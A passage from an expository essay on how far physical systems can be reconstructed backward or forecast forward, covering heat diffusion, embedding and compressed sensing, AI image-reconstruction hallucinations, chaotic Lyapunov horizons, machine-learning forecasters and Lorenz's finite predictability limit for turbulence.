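Heat spreads around a thin metal ring according to the equation ∂u/∂t = D ∂²u/∂x², where u is temperature, t is time, x is position along the ring and D is the diffusivity, which measures how quickly the metal evens out temperature differences. Any starting pattern is an average temperature plus a sum of ripples called harmonics, and the nth harmonic has n peaks around the ring. Over a time t, the height of each ripple is multiplied by exp(−Dk²t), where the wavenumber k is 2π divided by the distance between peaks. Fine ripples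 therefore fade much faster than broad ones.

Copper has a thermal diffusivity of 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ square metres per second, so in an insulated copper ring one metre in circumference, the nth harmonic of the temperature shrinks to exp(−0.263n²) of its starting height after one minute. Suppose every harmonic started out 10 °C high, and someone can now measure its height to within 0.01 °C, a thousandth of the original. To recover the starting height, they have to divide the measured height by exp(−0.263n²), which multiplies the measurement error by exp(0.263n²).

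| Harmonic | Height after one minute | Error in the recovered starting height |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 °C | 0.013 °C |
| 3 | 0.94 °C | 0.11 °C |
| 5 | 0.014 °C | 7 °C |
| 6 | 0.0008 °C | 130 °C |
| 10 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ °C | 2.6 billion °C |

Only the first five harmonics are detectable, and the fifth is barely so. Instruments a thousand times more precise would detect two more. Detecting the tenth would require a precision of about 4 parts in 10¹². If the ring sat for an hour instead of a minute, even the first harmonic would have an amplitude of only about a millionth of a degree.

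The calculation also needs an accurate value for D, a property of copper. With D rounded to 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, the precision needed for the tenth harmonic is about 5 parts in 10¹¹. An error of 10 percent in D therefore changes the recovered height of that harmonic by a factor of about 14.

*Convergence Rates for Exponentially Ill-Posed Inverse Problems with Impulsive Noise* (2015) uses the same heated circle as an example of an exponentially ill-posed problem. Averaging reduces random errors only by the square root of the number of readings, so measuring the sixth harmonic as accurately as the fifth takes about 325 times as many readings. According to *Bayesian recovery of the initial condition for the heat equation* (2011), the error of the best possible method shrinks only as a power of the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio.

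Some approximate answers about the past are still useful, and as with forecasts, coarse-grained questions can be much easier to answer than detailed ones. In *Bayesian Inference for Initial Heat States with Gaussian Series Priors*, Giordano (2025) simulated an elliptical plate with one warm bump, took 1,000 noisy readings a short time later, and reconstructed the starting temperatures with an overall error of 18 percent, using a prior that favoured smooth patterns. The paper also reviews a result about sufficiently smooth weighted averages of the starting temperature. The error in these averages falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of readings, far faster than the error in the full pattern.

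### Where the missing information goes

The heat equation describes temperature, but the ring is made of atoms, and the laws that govern atoms work equally well forward and backward in time. *The Physics of Information* (2007) explains that a probability distribution over a system's exact states keeps the same entropy as it evolves under these laws. Only the coarse-grained entropy grows. In principle, then, a reasoner that knew the exact state of every atom after a minute could calculate the starting temperatures perfectly. It can't do the same from the thermometer readings, because they don't give the exact state of every atom.

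The simplest example of what readings leave out is the correlations between molecules in a gas. Two molecules that have never collided have unrelated velocities. After they collide, their velocities are correlated, so knowing one helps to work out the other. Later collisions spread these correlations over more and more molecules. A table of how many molecules are in each place and how fast they are moving doesn't include the correlations. Balian's *Information in statistical physics* describes the growth of entropy as a loss of information from the variables that someone tracks to those that nobody does.

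*One-sided convergence in the Boltzmann-Grad limit* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2016) reviews a theorem by Oscar Lanford about a gas of tiny hard balls whose starting positions and velocities are as independent as possible. As the balls become smaller and more numerous, the gas follows Boltzmann's equation, which works in only one direction of time, even though every collision is reversible. The derivation neglects certain arrangements of the balls because their total probability shrinks to zero. But retracing the motion depends on those arrangements, so the limit loses the information needed to retrace it. Lanford's proof covered only short times. *Hilbert's sixth problem* (2025) extends the derivation to long times and on to the equations of fluid motion.

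Recording the correlations is hopeless in practice. A cubic metre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and storing their positions and velocities with only ten bits per number would take 1.5 × 10²⁷ bits. Ten bits would still be far too coarse, because collisions magnify small errors. A better thermometer would not help either, because the random motion of the atoms in a one-kilogram copper ring at room temperature makes the height of each harmonic fluctuate by about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ °C, twice what remains of the tenth ripple.

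If a reasoner runs the atomic laws backwards from every arrangement of atoms that fits the temperature readings, and treats those arrangements as equally likely, it gets the past wrong. Nearly all the arrangements become more uniform when run backwards, just as they do when run forwards. To conclude that someone recently heated one side of the ring, the reasoner has to assume that the past was less uniform than the present.

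Experimenters can sometimes get the information back by acting on the system itself. In the 1950s Erwin Hahn used magnetic pulses to make the spins of atomic nuclei point the same way. The spins rotated at slightly different speeds, so they soon pointed in many directions and their combined signal faded. A second pulse then put the fastest spins furthest behind. After as much time as had passed between the pulses, they caught up and the signal returned as a "spin echo". The second pulse could only work while the spins were still there, and no analysis of a recording of the faded signal could have replaced the echo.

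Hahn's pulse didn't reverse the forces between the spins, so his echoes gradually weakened. Later experiments reversed those forces too, but according to *Loschmidt echo in many-spin systems* (2017), their echoes also decay, because the pulses are imperfect and the experimenters can't control everything that affects the spins.

### When one variable is enough

In other cases, partial data determine much more than one might expect. A photograph of a swinging pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is moving. A second photograph, taken a moment later, shows the direction and speed. Floris Takens proved a general version of this result in 1981.

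When a smooth, deterministic system has settled into its long-run pattern of motion, the states in that pattern form its attractor, of dimension d. We can group each reading of a single measured quantity y with earlier ones, separated by a fixed delay τ, to get a list of m entries, y(t), y(t − τ), y(t − 2τ) and so on. If m is more than 2d, then for almost every smooth choice of measured quantity, each list corresponds to exactly one state on the attractor.

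A loop of string shows where the factor of two comes from. The loop is one-dimensional, and each point on it stands for a state of the system. Drawn on two-dimensional paper, the loop may cross itself, and a reasoner couldn't tell which of the two states at a crossing the system was in. In three dimensions the strands can pass without touching, and a slight nudge removes any accidental contact. *A probabilistic Takens theorem* (2018) shows that about half as many entries are enough if one can ignore a set of states with zero probability.

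Together the lists trace a distorted copy of the attractor. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) notes that the copy has the same dimension and rates of error growth as the original. A long record of one variable can therefore be enough to study and forecast a system with several hidden variables, though it doesn't reveal what those variables are.

The theorem assumes an infinitely long record without noise, as *Chaotic time series Part I* points out. The copy may place two very different states close together, so even slight noise can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred state, according to *Stabilizing Embedology* (2016). *A First Analysis of the Stability of Takens' Embedding* (2014) says that people usually respond to this problem by using more entries than the theorem requires. They also have to choose the delay carefully. If it is too short, successive readings are nearly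 identical and noise swamps the difference between them, while too long a delay in a chaotic system makes the readings almost unrelated.

The amount of data needed also grows quickly with the dimension. Forecasting from the copy means finding earlier moments that resemble the present one. In d dimensions, a forecaster needs roughly 10^d readings to expect a match within a tenth of the range in every direction. That is a thousand readings for three dimensions and 10²⁰ for twenty. The copy also covers only the long-run motion. The insulated copper ring always settles at a uniform temperature, so its attractor for a given amount of heat is a single point, and no one can recover the starting pattern from it.

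### When few measurements are enough

Compressed sensing works for sparse signals, meaning signals in which most of the numbers are zero. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the signal's numbers. With fewer measurements than numbers, no method can recover every possible signal. But *Topics in Compressed Sensing* (2009) notes that if only s of the numbers are non-zero, 2s measurements are enough in theory, even if nobody knows in advance which ones they are.

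Suppose a single weight is hidden under a cloth at one of a thousand numbered positions on a very light plank. Two measurements, the total weight and the turning force about one end, are enough to find it, because dividing the turning force by the weight gives the position. A 1 percent error in the turning force would move the answer from position 500 to 505. Wrongly assuming that there is only one weight can cause a larger error, because two equal weights at positions 100 and 900 give the same readings as one weight, twice as heavy, at position 500.

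With many non-zero numbers, trying every combination of places would take far too long. The standard shortcut is to choose, from all the signals that fit the measurements, the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. This usually needs somewhat more than 2s measurements. *Stable Signal Recovery from Incomplete and Inaccurate Measurements* proves that the error then stays proportional to the noise, and that the method also works for signals that are only approximately sparse. The measurements must satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which roughly means that no sparse signal looks much weaker or stronger in the measurements than it is. The cooling ring violates this condition badly, because a starting pattern containing only the tenth harmonic is as sparse as possible but almost invisible after a minute.

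### What a good prior can fill in

Sparsity is a form of prior knowledge, which can make up for a great deal of missing data. If a witness saw someone heat the copper ring at a single point, the first harmonic is enough to find that point, because the harmonic peaks there. The witness supplied information about this particular ring, whereas experience with other rings gives only the odds that this one was heated at a single point.

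Suppose one patient in a hundred has a certain small lesion, and a fast scan gives the same data with or without it. After the scan, the probability of a lesion is still 1 percent. A program that always draws healthy tissue there will be right for 99 patients in 100, and its pictures may look perfect, but the healthy tissue they show is no evidence that a patient doesn't have the lesion.

Modern image reconstruction often uses diffusion models, AI systems that learn from examples what realistic images look like. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) distinguishes visibly implausible errors from plausible details that the measurements don't support. The unsupported details are more worrying because nobody can spot them just by looking.

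*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) quotes a medical study of an AI method for speeding up MRI scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5 percent of cases, yet 84.8 percent of the accelerated scans contained new artifacts. In two patients, the accelerated scans showed false marks in the brain's temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for signs of disease. Other scans of the same patients showed no lesions there.

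Better training can't remove this problem entirely. If two realistic images differ by a small detail that changes the measurements by less than the noise, a program that confidently restores the detail when it is real will also add it when it isn't. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method will add small false details if its answers change too little when the measurements change, or if it fits the data but produces too narrow a range of answers. They also prove that if a method produces only realistic images that fit the measurements, its false details can't be larger than the greatest difference between two realistic images that could have produced the same measurements. Their algorithms estimate the range of possible images for a given scan, so a doctor could check whether a suspicious mark is too small for the scan to show reliably and, if so, order a slower scan.

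## How far ahead can a chaotic system be predicted?

Chaos is deterministic motion in which small errors grow exponentially on average. Even a reasoner with the right law, unlimited computing power and very precise knowledge of the present can therefore forecast a chaotic system only for a limited time. How long depends on how small the errors are at the start and how fast they grow.

### The price of a longer forecast

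Imagine two copies of a system that start in almost the same state, a small distance δ₀ apart. If the system is chaotic, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

The number λ is the Lyapunov exponent, and 1/λ is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of up to Δ can set δ(t) equal to Δ and solve for the time:

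T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

If Δ is about as large as the full range of the motion, T is the prediction horizon, after which a forecast is no better than the system's long-run statistics. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, points out that T depends mostly on λ, because the logarithm changes slowly.

For example, a starting error of one part in a thousand gives a horizon of 6.9 Lyapunov times, since ln 1,000 is 6.9. One part in a million gives 13.8, and one part in a billion gives 20.7. Each extra 6.9 Lyapunov times requires a thousand times more precision.

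In the fish pond from the first section, the population r becomes 4r(1 − r) each week. Vitányi notes that writing r as sin²(πx) turns this law into the doubling map for x. An error in x doubles every week, so λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per week. Someone who knows x to one part in a thousand can forecast the pond for about ten weeks.

The formula is approximate. Errors stop growing exponentially once they are nearly as large as the range of the motion. The exponent is also a long-run average, and the actual rate can vary a lot over time. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023), for example, describes three bodies under gravity as switching repeatedly between regular and chaotic motion. A system has as many exponents as its state has dimensions, and the λ in the formula is the largest of them. A tiny sphere of possible starting states stretches into a lengthening ellipsoid,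 and the largest exponent soon dominates the error.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) applies this reasoning to an idealised game of pinball. Three disks of radius R = 2 cm stand in a triangle, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. The ball bounces among them without losing speed.

Suppose the ball's path misses the centre of a disk of radius R by a distance b. The ball hits the disk at an angle θ from the perpendicular to its surface, where b = R sin θ. A second ball on a parallel path, a tiny distance db to the side, hits at an angle that differs by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R. Each ball bounces off at the angle at which it arrived, so their new directions differ by 2dθ. After crossing a gap of length L, they are at least 2L dθ apart, so the error has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, which is 5.

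After 12 bounces, the error has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom, has become 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so the forecaster can't tell whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it.

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces, because quantum mechanics prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. Heninger's account of how the error grows is correct, but quantum mechanics allows far more precision than that for such a heavy object.

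Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the uncertainties in position and velocity, Δx and Δv, satisfy Δx Δv ≥ ħ/2m, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass. A real pinball weighs about 80 grams. If its position is uncertain by 10⁻¹⁰ metres, its velocity must be uncertain by at least about 7 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second, which is negligible. Reducing Δx improves the forecast until the velocity uncertainty adds as much error to the ball's position at the next disk as Δx does. This happens at about Δx = √(ħt/2m), where t is the time the ball takes to reach the disk. At one metre per second, t is 0.05 seconds and the two errors add up to about 10⁻¹⁷ metres.

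This floor is ten million times lower than Heninger's, but it extends the prediction by only ten bounces, from 12 to 22. Better calculation doesn't help below this floor. Heninger explains that the ball's quantum wave spreads at the same rate as the classical error, until the ball has some chance of being almost anywhere on the table. Physics then gives the odds of each position, but not which one an observer will see.

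Two other simplifications in the calculation have opposite effects on how fast the error grows. First, it treats the two paths as parallel before every bounce, although they diverge after the first. Correcting this raises the growth to about 6.9-fold per head-on bounce. Second, it treats the ball as a point. A real pinball is 2.7 cm across, so its centre moves as if the disks had a radius of 3.35 cm and the gaps were 2.3 cm. With both corrections, the error grows about threefold per head-on bounce, and the quantum floor would allow about 32 bounces.

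So there is nothing special about the number 12. A real machine would do worse than any of these figures, because its surfaces are rough and its parts vibrate. But no reasonable correction would make a long game predictable. Even with threefold growth, forecasting 1,000 bounces would require a starting error of around 10⁻⁴⁸⁰ metres. (Skilled players avoid the problem by catching the ball on a flipper and aiming again.)

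### Why the forecaster runs out of digits

Each step of the doubling map moves the next binary digit of the starting value into the leading place. Other chaotic systems similarly magnify details of the starting state that were too small to measure, until those details determine what happens next.

The Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, h, measures how fast this happens. We can divide the possible states into small cells and record which cell the system is in at each step. States that start in the same cell soon move into different ones, so the number of possible records grows with their length. After n steps, about 2^(hn) records account for nearly all the probability. So h is the number of new bits each step adds to the record, in the limit of very small cells and long records.

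Pesin's identity equates this entropy, h, with the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, divided by ln 2 to convert it to bits. Negative exponents don't count because an instrument that can't resolve differences within a cell can't detect errors shrinking there. The identity holds if the system's long-run distribution is smooth along the directions in which errors grow. In general, h can't be larger than this sum. The doubling map's only exponent is ln 2, so it produces exactly one bit per step.

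In 1982, A. A. Brudno published a theorem connecting this entropy to the Kolmogorov complexity of a single record. *Fiber entropy and algorithmic complexity of random orbits* (Zimmermann, 2021) gives a version for ergodic systems, whose states don't split into separate regions that the motion never leaves. For almost every starting state, the length of the shortest program that prints the record, divided by the number of steps, approaches the entropy rate as the record grows.

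"Almost every" allows exceptions. In the doubling map, the starting number 1/3 has the binary digits 010101..., which a very short program can print. The fractional part of π is another exception. But a starting number picked at random has zero probability of being an exception.

Brudno's theorem implies that no method of calculation can remove the need for precise data. Suppose a forecaster can predict N steps of a typical record, cell by cell, from n bits about the starting state. Those n bits, together with the law and the forecasting method, which have a fixed length of c bits, make up a program that prints the record. The shortest such program has about hN bits, so n must be at least about hN − c. The number of bits needed therefore grows in proportion to N, no matter how much computing power the forecaster has.

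In regular motion, such as a clock hand turning at a steady speed, an error in the speed causes an error in position that grows in proportion to time. Forecasting a thousand times further ahead therefore takes only about ten more bits of precision, whereas in a chaotic system it takes about a thousand times as many bits.

Watching the system for longer doesn't necessarily help either. Vitányi considers an observer of the doubling map who sees only whether each number is in the left or right half of the interval, and uses all the earlier observations to guess which half the next number will be in. For almost every starting number, any computable method of guessing is right exactly half the time in the long run. A better method could be used to compress the starting number's random digits, which is impossible.

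### Planets and black holes

The solar system, Laplace's best example of successful prediction, is also chaotic. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how this was discovered. Computers in the 1980s were too slow to simulate all the planets over very long periods, so Laskar averaged out their motion around the Sun and kept only the gradual changes in the shapes and tilts of their orbits. His equations had 153,824 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years. In 1989 he used them to show that the inner planets, from Mercury to Mars, have a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years.

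According to Laskar, an error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to 150 metres after 10 million years and to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million years. These figures assume that errors grow tenfold every 10 million years. With a Lyapunov time of exactly 5 million years, errors would grow 7.4-fold over the same period and would reach 150 million kilometres only about 15 million years later.

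| System | Time for an error to grow tenfold | Starting error | Horizon | Horizon with a million times more precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish pond | 3.3 weeks | 1 part in 1,000 | 10 weeks | 30 weeks |
| Heninger's pinball | 1.4 bounces | 10⁻¹⁰ m | 12 bounces | 20 bounces |
| The Earth's position in its orbit | 10 million years | 15 m | 100 million years | 160 million years |

If errors grow at Laskar's rate, knowing the Earth's position to within the Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, would let us predict its position for about 460 million years, a tenth of the solar system's age. Physicists doubt that their present theories of space and gravity work at scales smaller than the Planck length.

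Asteroids and passing stars can also disturb the planets' orbits. *Passing Stars as an Important Driver of Paleoclimate* (2024) puts the horizon for the detailed shape of the Earth's orbit at about 70 million years if only the planets are included, and about 60 million once encounters between large asteroids are added. It argues that passing stars shorten the horizon by about another tenth. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) disputes that passing stars matter over the past 56 million years. Even with a hypothetical very close pass by the star HD 7977 added 2.86 million years ago, its simulation gave practically the same orbit for the Earth back to about 70 million years ago.

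Zeebe (2022), in *Reduced variations in Earth's and Mars' orbital inclination and Earth's obliquity*, gives a limit of about 50 million years for calculations based on present astronomical observations. Records of the ancient climate provide additional evidence about the past, but nothing comparable exists for the future. For example, one of the calculated histories has unusually small changes in the Earth's tilt between about 58 and 48 million years ago, and the climate records are consistent with this.

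Three bodies of similar mass can be much less predictable than the planets. Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020), in *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, simulated three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. Eventually one escapes and the other two stay together as a pair. The researchers then ran each simulation backwards to see whether the masses returned to their starting positions. Newton's laws are reversible, so if the masses didn't return, chaos must have magnified tiny errors in the calculation.

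The simulations covered 1,212 starting arrangements at different levels of accuracy. At close to ordinary computer precision, about 16 digits, roughly half failed the test. With errors as small as 10⁻⁷⁰, between 1 and 2 percent still failed. The longest run took a month.

Boekholt and colleagues applied the results to three black holes, each a million times as massive as the Sun and about a parsec apart (3.3 light years, or about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths). Their formula implies that up to 5 percent of such trios that start with no overall rotation would need precision finer than a Planck length to pass the test. They call these trios fundamentally unpredictable.

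That conclusion goes a little beyond the calculation, which uses Newton's laws and assumes that positions have no meaning below the Planck length. Quantum uncertainty may limit the forecast before the Planck length does. The estimate used for the pinball gives an uncertainty of at least about 10⁻³⁰ metres in each black hole's position over the thousands of years they take to fall together, which is tens of thousands of times the Planck length. In practice, the pull of nearby stars would ruin the forecast much sooner.

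Some trios are less sensitive. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) maps how the outcome depends on the starting state, and finds regular regions among the chaotic ones at every scale it examines. In the finest map, neighbouring starting positions differ by 1/320 of a Planck length, which doesn't change the outcome within a regular region. A forecaster can therefore sometimes establish that a particular trio is predictable, even though three-body motion in general is chaotic.

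### What stays predictable

Chaos often makes averages easier to predict. It stretches and mixes the possible states so thoroughly that nearly all starting points lead to the same long-run statistics, and a forecaster doesn't need to know where the system started to predict them.

In the fish pond, x spends equal amounts of time in equal parts of its range. Since r = sin²(πx), the population averages half of what the pond can hold and exceeds 90 percent of it in about one week in five. These figures hold for next year and for a thousand years from now, as long as the law stays the same, though nobody could say which weeks will be crowded.

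Boekholt and colleagues found the same pattern with their three bodies. When they reduced the calculation errors from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷⁰, individual trios broke up at very different times, but the overall distribution of lifetimes did not detectably change. The less precise calculation is therefore enough to estimate how long such trios usually last.

The shape of an attractor can also be predictable when the system's position on it isn't. Some properties of a system also change much more slowly than others. Mogavero, Hoang and Laskar (2023), in *Timescales of Chaos in the Inner Solar System*, calculated the other Lyapunov exponents for the inner planets and found timescales of up to about 500 million years, a hundred times the Lyapunov time. They traced the slowest changes to certain combinations of the orbits' shapes and tilts that stay almost constant. This helps explain why the planets are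 unlikely to collide soon, although their detailed motion is chaotic. Mercury's orbit has only about a 1 percent chance of becoming stretched enough to risk a collision or an ejection over the next 5 billion years.

Mogavero and colleagues describe the inner solar system as out of equilibrium, because the range of possible orbits keeps widening and never settles into a fixed distribution. The 1 percent therefore isn't a long-run average like the fish pond's. To estimate it, astronomers have to simulate many solar systems with slightly different starting states and count how many become unstable.

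Averages can also fail if a system has more than one attractor. An iron bob swinging over three magnets eventually stops above one of them. If it starts near a boundary between two outcomes, a tiny change in its starting position can change which magnet it stops above. The forecaster can easily calculate the average final position for each magnet, but may not know which of the three applies. If the law governing a system changes, for example as pollution slowly builds up in a lake, past statistics may describe a pattern that is about to end.

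### Machine-learning forecasters

The discussion so far has assumed that the forecaster knows the right law. Recent AI models try to forecast chaotic systems using only a record of their past behavior. *Panda* (Lai, Bao and Gilpin, 2025) trained one such model on 20,000 computer-generated chaotic systems. Without further training, the model can forecast systems it has never seen, including some real experiments.

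Researchers usually measure success by the valid prediction time, which is how long a forecast stays within a chosen error. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) tested several methods on 135 chaotic systems. Each method received a record about three Lyapunov times long and forecast the next five. The best method's forecasts stayed accurate for just over one Lyapunov time on average.

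Yao and Jiang (2026), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, used even shorter records, about one Lyapunov time long. Their system, which contains a pretrained language model, did better than nine rival methods. Its forecasts cover several Lyapunov times, but they may not stay accurate for that long.

Predicting a chaotic system one Lyapunov time ahead is a good result, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on time-series forecasting. Some studies have reported more than ten Lyapunov times, but only for models trained and tested on noise-free data. *Position* also notes that the reported horizon depends heavily on how much error the researcher chooses to allow.

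The horizon formula converts these valid prediction times into starting errors. If the tolerance is 30 percent of the system's range, one Lyapunov time corresponds to a starting error of about 11 percent, three to 1.5 percent, five to 0.2 percent and ten to about 0.001 percent. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* says that chaotic systems typically become unpredictable after three to five Lyapunov times. That range seems to reflect the accuracy of typical data and models, since a perfect model with 16-digit data could reach about 35 Lyapunov times.

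In this comparison, the starting error includes mistakes in the model as well as in the measurements. Better training can reduce the model's mistakes and so lengthen the forecast. It can't change λ, the rate at which errors grow, because that is a property of the system. A model in which errors grew more slowly than in the real system would be wrong. Once the model is nearly perfect, only better measurements can extend the forecast, and the precision they need grows exponentially with the forecast's length.

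One simple forecasting method finds the earlier moment in the record that most resembles the present and copies whatever came next. *Context parroting* (2025) found that this method beat several large pretrained models on chaotic systems. The forecast's starting error is the difference between the present and its closest match. For a system whose attractor has about two dimensions, a match ten times closer requires a record about a hundred times longer and extends the forecast by only about 2.3 Lyapunov times.

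Copying is bad at reproducing long-run behaviour, however, because it eventually repeats the same stretch of the record, and chaotic motion never exactly repeats. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, studied a model with only two adjustable numbers. In its simplest form, if z is the present state, c is the closest earlier state in the record and c′ is the state that followed c, the model predicts

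next state = c′ + α(z − c)

With α = 0, this is plain copying. Other values keep part of the difference between the present and its match, and some produce chaotic forecasts. Training the model to minimise short-term errors often led it to copy. It reproduced the long-run behaviour of chaotic systems only when it was trained to match the long-run distribution of states. The model was competitive with much larger ones.

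Training a model for short-term accuracy can also lead it to predict the average. Past the horizon, the average is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, even if the real system is rarely near it. *Context parroting* found that several pretrained models drifted towards the average too quickly. To avoid this, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, also penalised their model during training for getting the distribution of states wrong. On about 9,300 systems it had not seen before, the model reproduced long-run statistics better than earlier models did, and its short-term accuracy was competitive.

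A model that matches the statistics of a system's past can still fail to predict its collapse. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?*, Zhai, Grebogi and Lai (2026) tested this on systems including a simulated food chain, in which predators eat consumers, which eat a resource. A number K describes how much of the resource the environment can support. Below K = 0.99976, the populations fluctuate chaotically forever. Above it, they fluctuate for a while, and then the predators die out.

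The researchers trained models on data from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, then gave them K = 1.0 as input. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, had forecast the training cases accurately for several Lyapunov times, but at K = 1.0 they predicted that the fluctuations would continue. They never predicted a collapse in any of the study's four systems, although the researchers repeated each experiment 50 times. Training them on a wider range of conditions or changing their size didn't help.

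A much smaller kind of network, called a reservoir computer, did predict the collapses. Its internal connections are random and fixed, and training adjusts only how it turns its internal activity into an output. Zhai and colleagues suggest that it does better because it is itself a dynamical system, so its behaviour can change with K as the real system's does. But it couldn't predict when the collapse would happen. Different trained copies gave different times, and so did the same copy started from different parts of the record.

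## Can better measurement always extend a forecast?

In ordinary chaos, more precise measurements always allow a longer forecast, although the precision needed grows exponentially with the forecast's length. The American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this isn't true of some fluids. Two almost identical states of such a fluid become as different as two randomly chosen states within a fixed time, which "cannot be lengthened by reducing the amplitude of the initial error". If the atmosphere is such a fluid, there is a limit beyond which better instruments can't extend weather forecasts.

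### Why the smallest errors grow fastest

Lorenz's argument depends on the atmosphere having motions of many sizes. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) gives a doubling time of about three days for errors in the position and strength of a low-pressure system, which may be 1,000 km across. Errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the small eddies below the clouds double faster still. All these motions affect each other, so an error in an eddy soon spreads to a cloud and eventually to the whole weather system.

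Better instruments can confine the errors to smaller eddies. The errors then pass through more sizes of eddy before reaching the largest, but each added step takes less time than the one after it.

Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, describe a version of the argument by the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. In turbulence, energy passes from large eddies to smaller ones at a steady rate, ε. An eddy of size ℓ has a typical speed of about (εℓ)^(1/3), so it turns over in a time of about

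ℓ/(εℓ)^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3)/ε^(1/3)

For example, an eddy one-eighth the size of another moves half as fast but has only an eighth as far to go, so it turns over in a quarter of the time.

Suppose an error takes about one turnover to spread to eddies twice as large. Halving the size multiplies this time by (1/2)^(2/3), or 0.63. If the last and slowest step takes a time T, an error that starts in infinitely small eddies takes

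T(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + 0.63³ + ...) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T

to make the largest eddies unpredictable. The table shows what happens if the largest eddies are 1,000 km across and T is five days, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| Size of the eddies where the error starts | Time until the largest eddies are unpredictable |
|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 5 days |
| 500 km | 8.1 days |
| 250 km | 10.1 days |
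| 1 km | 13.4 days |
| 1 m | 13.5 days |
| Infinitely small | 13.5 days |

Observing every eddy down to a metre instead of a kilometre would lengthen the forecast by about two hours. Going from a metre to a millimetre would add about 70 seconds.

The factor of 2.7 is rough. If the error spread to eddies four times as large with each turnover, the total would be only 1.7T. Palmer uses a simpler example, in which each halving of a weather model's grid spacing adds half as much forecast time as the previous one. Repeated halving could then extend a seven-day forecast toward 14 days but never beyond.

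### A growth rate that depends on the error

The formula for the horizon of a chaotic system assumes that all small errors grow at the same rate, λ. Valadão and colleagues use a rate λ(δ) that depends on δ, the size of the error in the fluid's speed. In turbulence this rate is about ε/δ², so an error ten times smaller grows a hundred times faster.

An error that grows at this rate increases by δ × λ(δ), or ε/δ, per unit of time. Its square then increases at a constant rate of 2ε, and the time it takes to grow from δ₀ to Δ is about

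T = (Δ² − δ₀²)/2ε

This forecast time stays finite even if the starting error δ₀ is zero. A starting error of a tenth of Δ gives 99 percent of the longest possible forecast, and a hundredth gives 99.99 percent. In ordinary chaos, by contrast, each tenfold reduction in the starting error adds 2.3 Lyapunov times to the forecast.

The rule fails for extremely small errors. Air's viscosity, or internal friction, smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre. Errors too small to disturb the smallest surviving eddies grow exponentially, so better measurement can in principle extend the forecast again, but only very slightly. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, the formula that Valadão and colleagues give implies that extending the forecast by 100 seconds requires a starting error about 10^13,700 times smaller.

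Long before that, the random motion of the air's molecules would become important. Valadão and colleagues tested its effect in a shell model, a simplified model of turbulence with a single velocity for each size of eddy. They ran pairs of simulations from identical starting states, with different random noise to represent the molecular motion. The two simulations in each pair diverged, and once the differences between them were large enough, they grew at the same rate as in simulations without noise.

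In 1972 Lorenz gave a talk that asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. *The real butterfly effect*, a historical review, argues that he meant the finite horizon, though many people now use "butterfly effect" to mean ordinary chaos. Pielke, Shen and Zeng (2024), in *Butterfly effects*, say a real butterfly couldn't cause the tornado because friction between molecules would wipe out such a small disturbance. Palmer replies, under the same title, that their argument isn't a rigorous proof and that recent work suggests even single molecules might matter.

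In the shell model, disturbances smaller than the smallest eddies shrank at first, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before they grew. Molecular noise kept them from shrinking further. The forecast horizon would therefore be finite even without butterflies, because molecular motion would still introduce small errors.

The argument is not a proof, and Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the limit follows from the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard equations of fluid motion. The question is closely related to one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, which asks whether those equations always have smooth, unique solutions.

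### Where the two weeks come from

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the idea that weather is unpredictable beyond two weeks, often credited to Lorenz, to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues. In an early computer model of the atmosphere, errors doubled every five days, which implies about sevenfold growth in two weeks. Charney and colleagues extrapolated from this fixed doubling time, without claiming that small errors grow faster.

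The main objection to Lorenz's model, given in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that doesn't suit large weather systems. In that distribution, energy falls with the wavenumber k (the number of waves in a given distance) as k^(−5/3), but both theory and observation favour k^(−3) for large weather systems.

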